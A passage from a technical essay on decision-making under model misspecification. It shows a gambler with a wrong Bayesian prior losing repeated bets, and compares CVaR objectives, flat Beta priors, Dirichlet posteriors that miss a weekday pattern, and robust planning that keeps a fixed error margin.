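| 100 | 0.000001 | 5.1 | 5.1 | −1.5 |

At first, the gambler is too cautious to bet. After 100 results the epistemic penalty has vanished, and the gambler bets on every round and loses. A tail fraction of 0.01 would not prevent this, because the gambler would then decline to bet only if the fraction were below about four in a million. Reweighting the prior only delays the outcome. If an adversary set the gambler's initial probability for the pessimistic model to 99 per cent, 34 evenly split results would reduce it to about one half.

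A pooled objective gives some protection for a single bet. Even under the 0.7 model, a loss has probability 0.3, so the pooled CVaR at a tail fraction of 0.2 is −18 and the gambler declines the bet. But over a commitment to 100 bets, good and bad luck largely cancel, so the CVaR is about +300 and the gambler accepts an expected loss of 150.

The data suggest that the prior is wrong, since a win probability of 0.7 would produce 50 or fewer wins in 100 only about once in 45,000 times. Bayes' rule does not detect this because it only compares the candidates with one another. A network trained on the same two win probabilities would have the same problem. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that ambiguity is the awareness that the true explanation may be missing from one's hypotheses, but they tested their ensemble on new colours, not on familiar colours in proportions absent from training.

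A flat Beta prior solves the problem here, since after 50 wins and 50 losses it gives a mean of 0.5 and the gambler declines the bet. But wide priors over probabilities do not correct for everything a model leaves out. Suppose a road is slow every Monday and fast on all other days, and the taxi's model omits the day of the week. After a few years, its Dirichlet posterior concentrates around a one-in-seven chance of delay. The epistemic penalty is then close to zero every day, including Mondays, when the delay is certain.

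Another response is to plan for a range of models around the estimate and not let that range close as data accumulate. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) gives a sampling method for robust planning in which the amount of computation does not depend on the number of states. On two benchmarks with misspecified dynamics, it had far fewer catastrophic failures than a non-robust planner of the same kind. In the bet, a gambler who always allowed for an error of 0.2 would treat the estimate of 0.7 as 0.5 and rightly pass. If the win probability really were 0.7, the same gambler would give up an average of 5.1 per round, however much data arrived.
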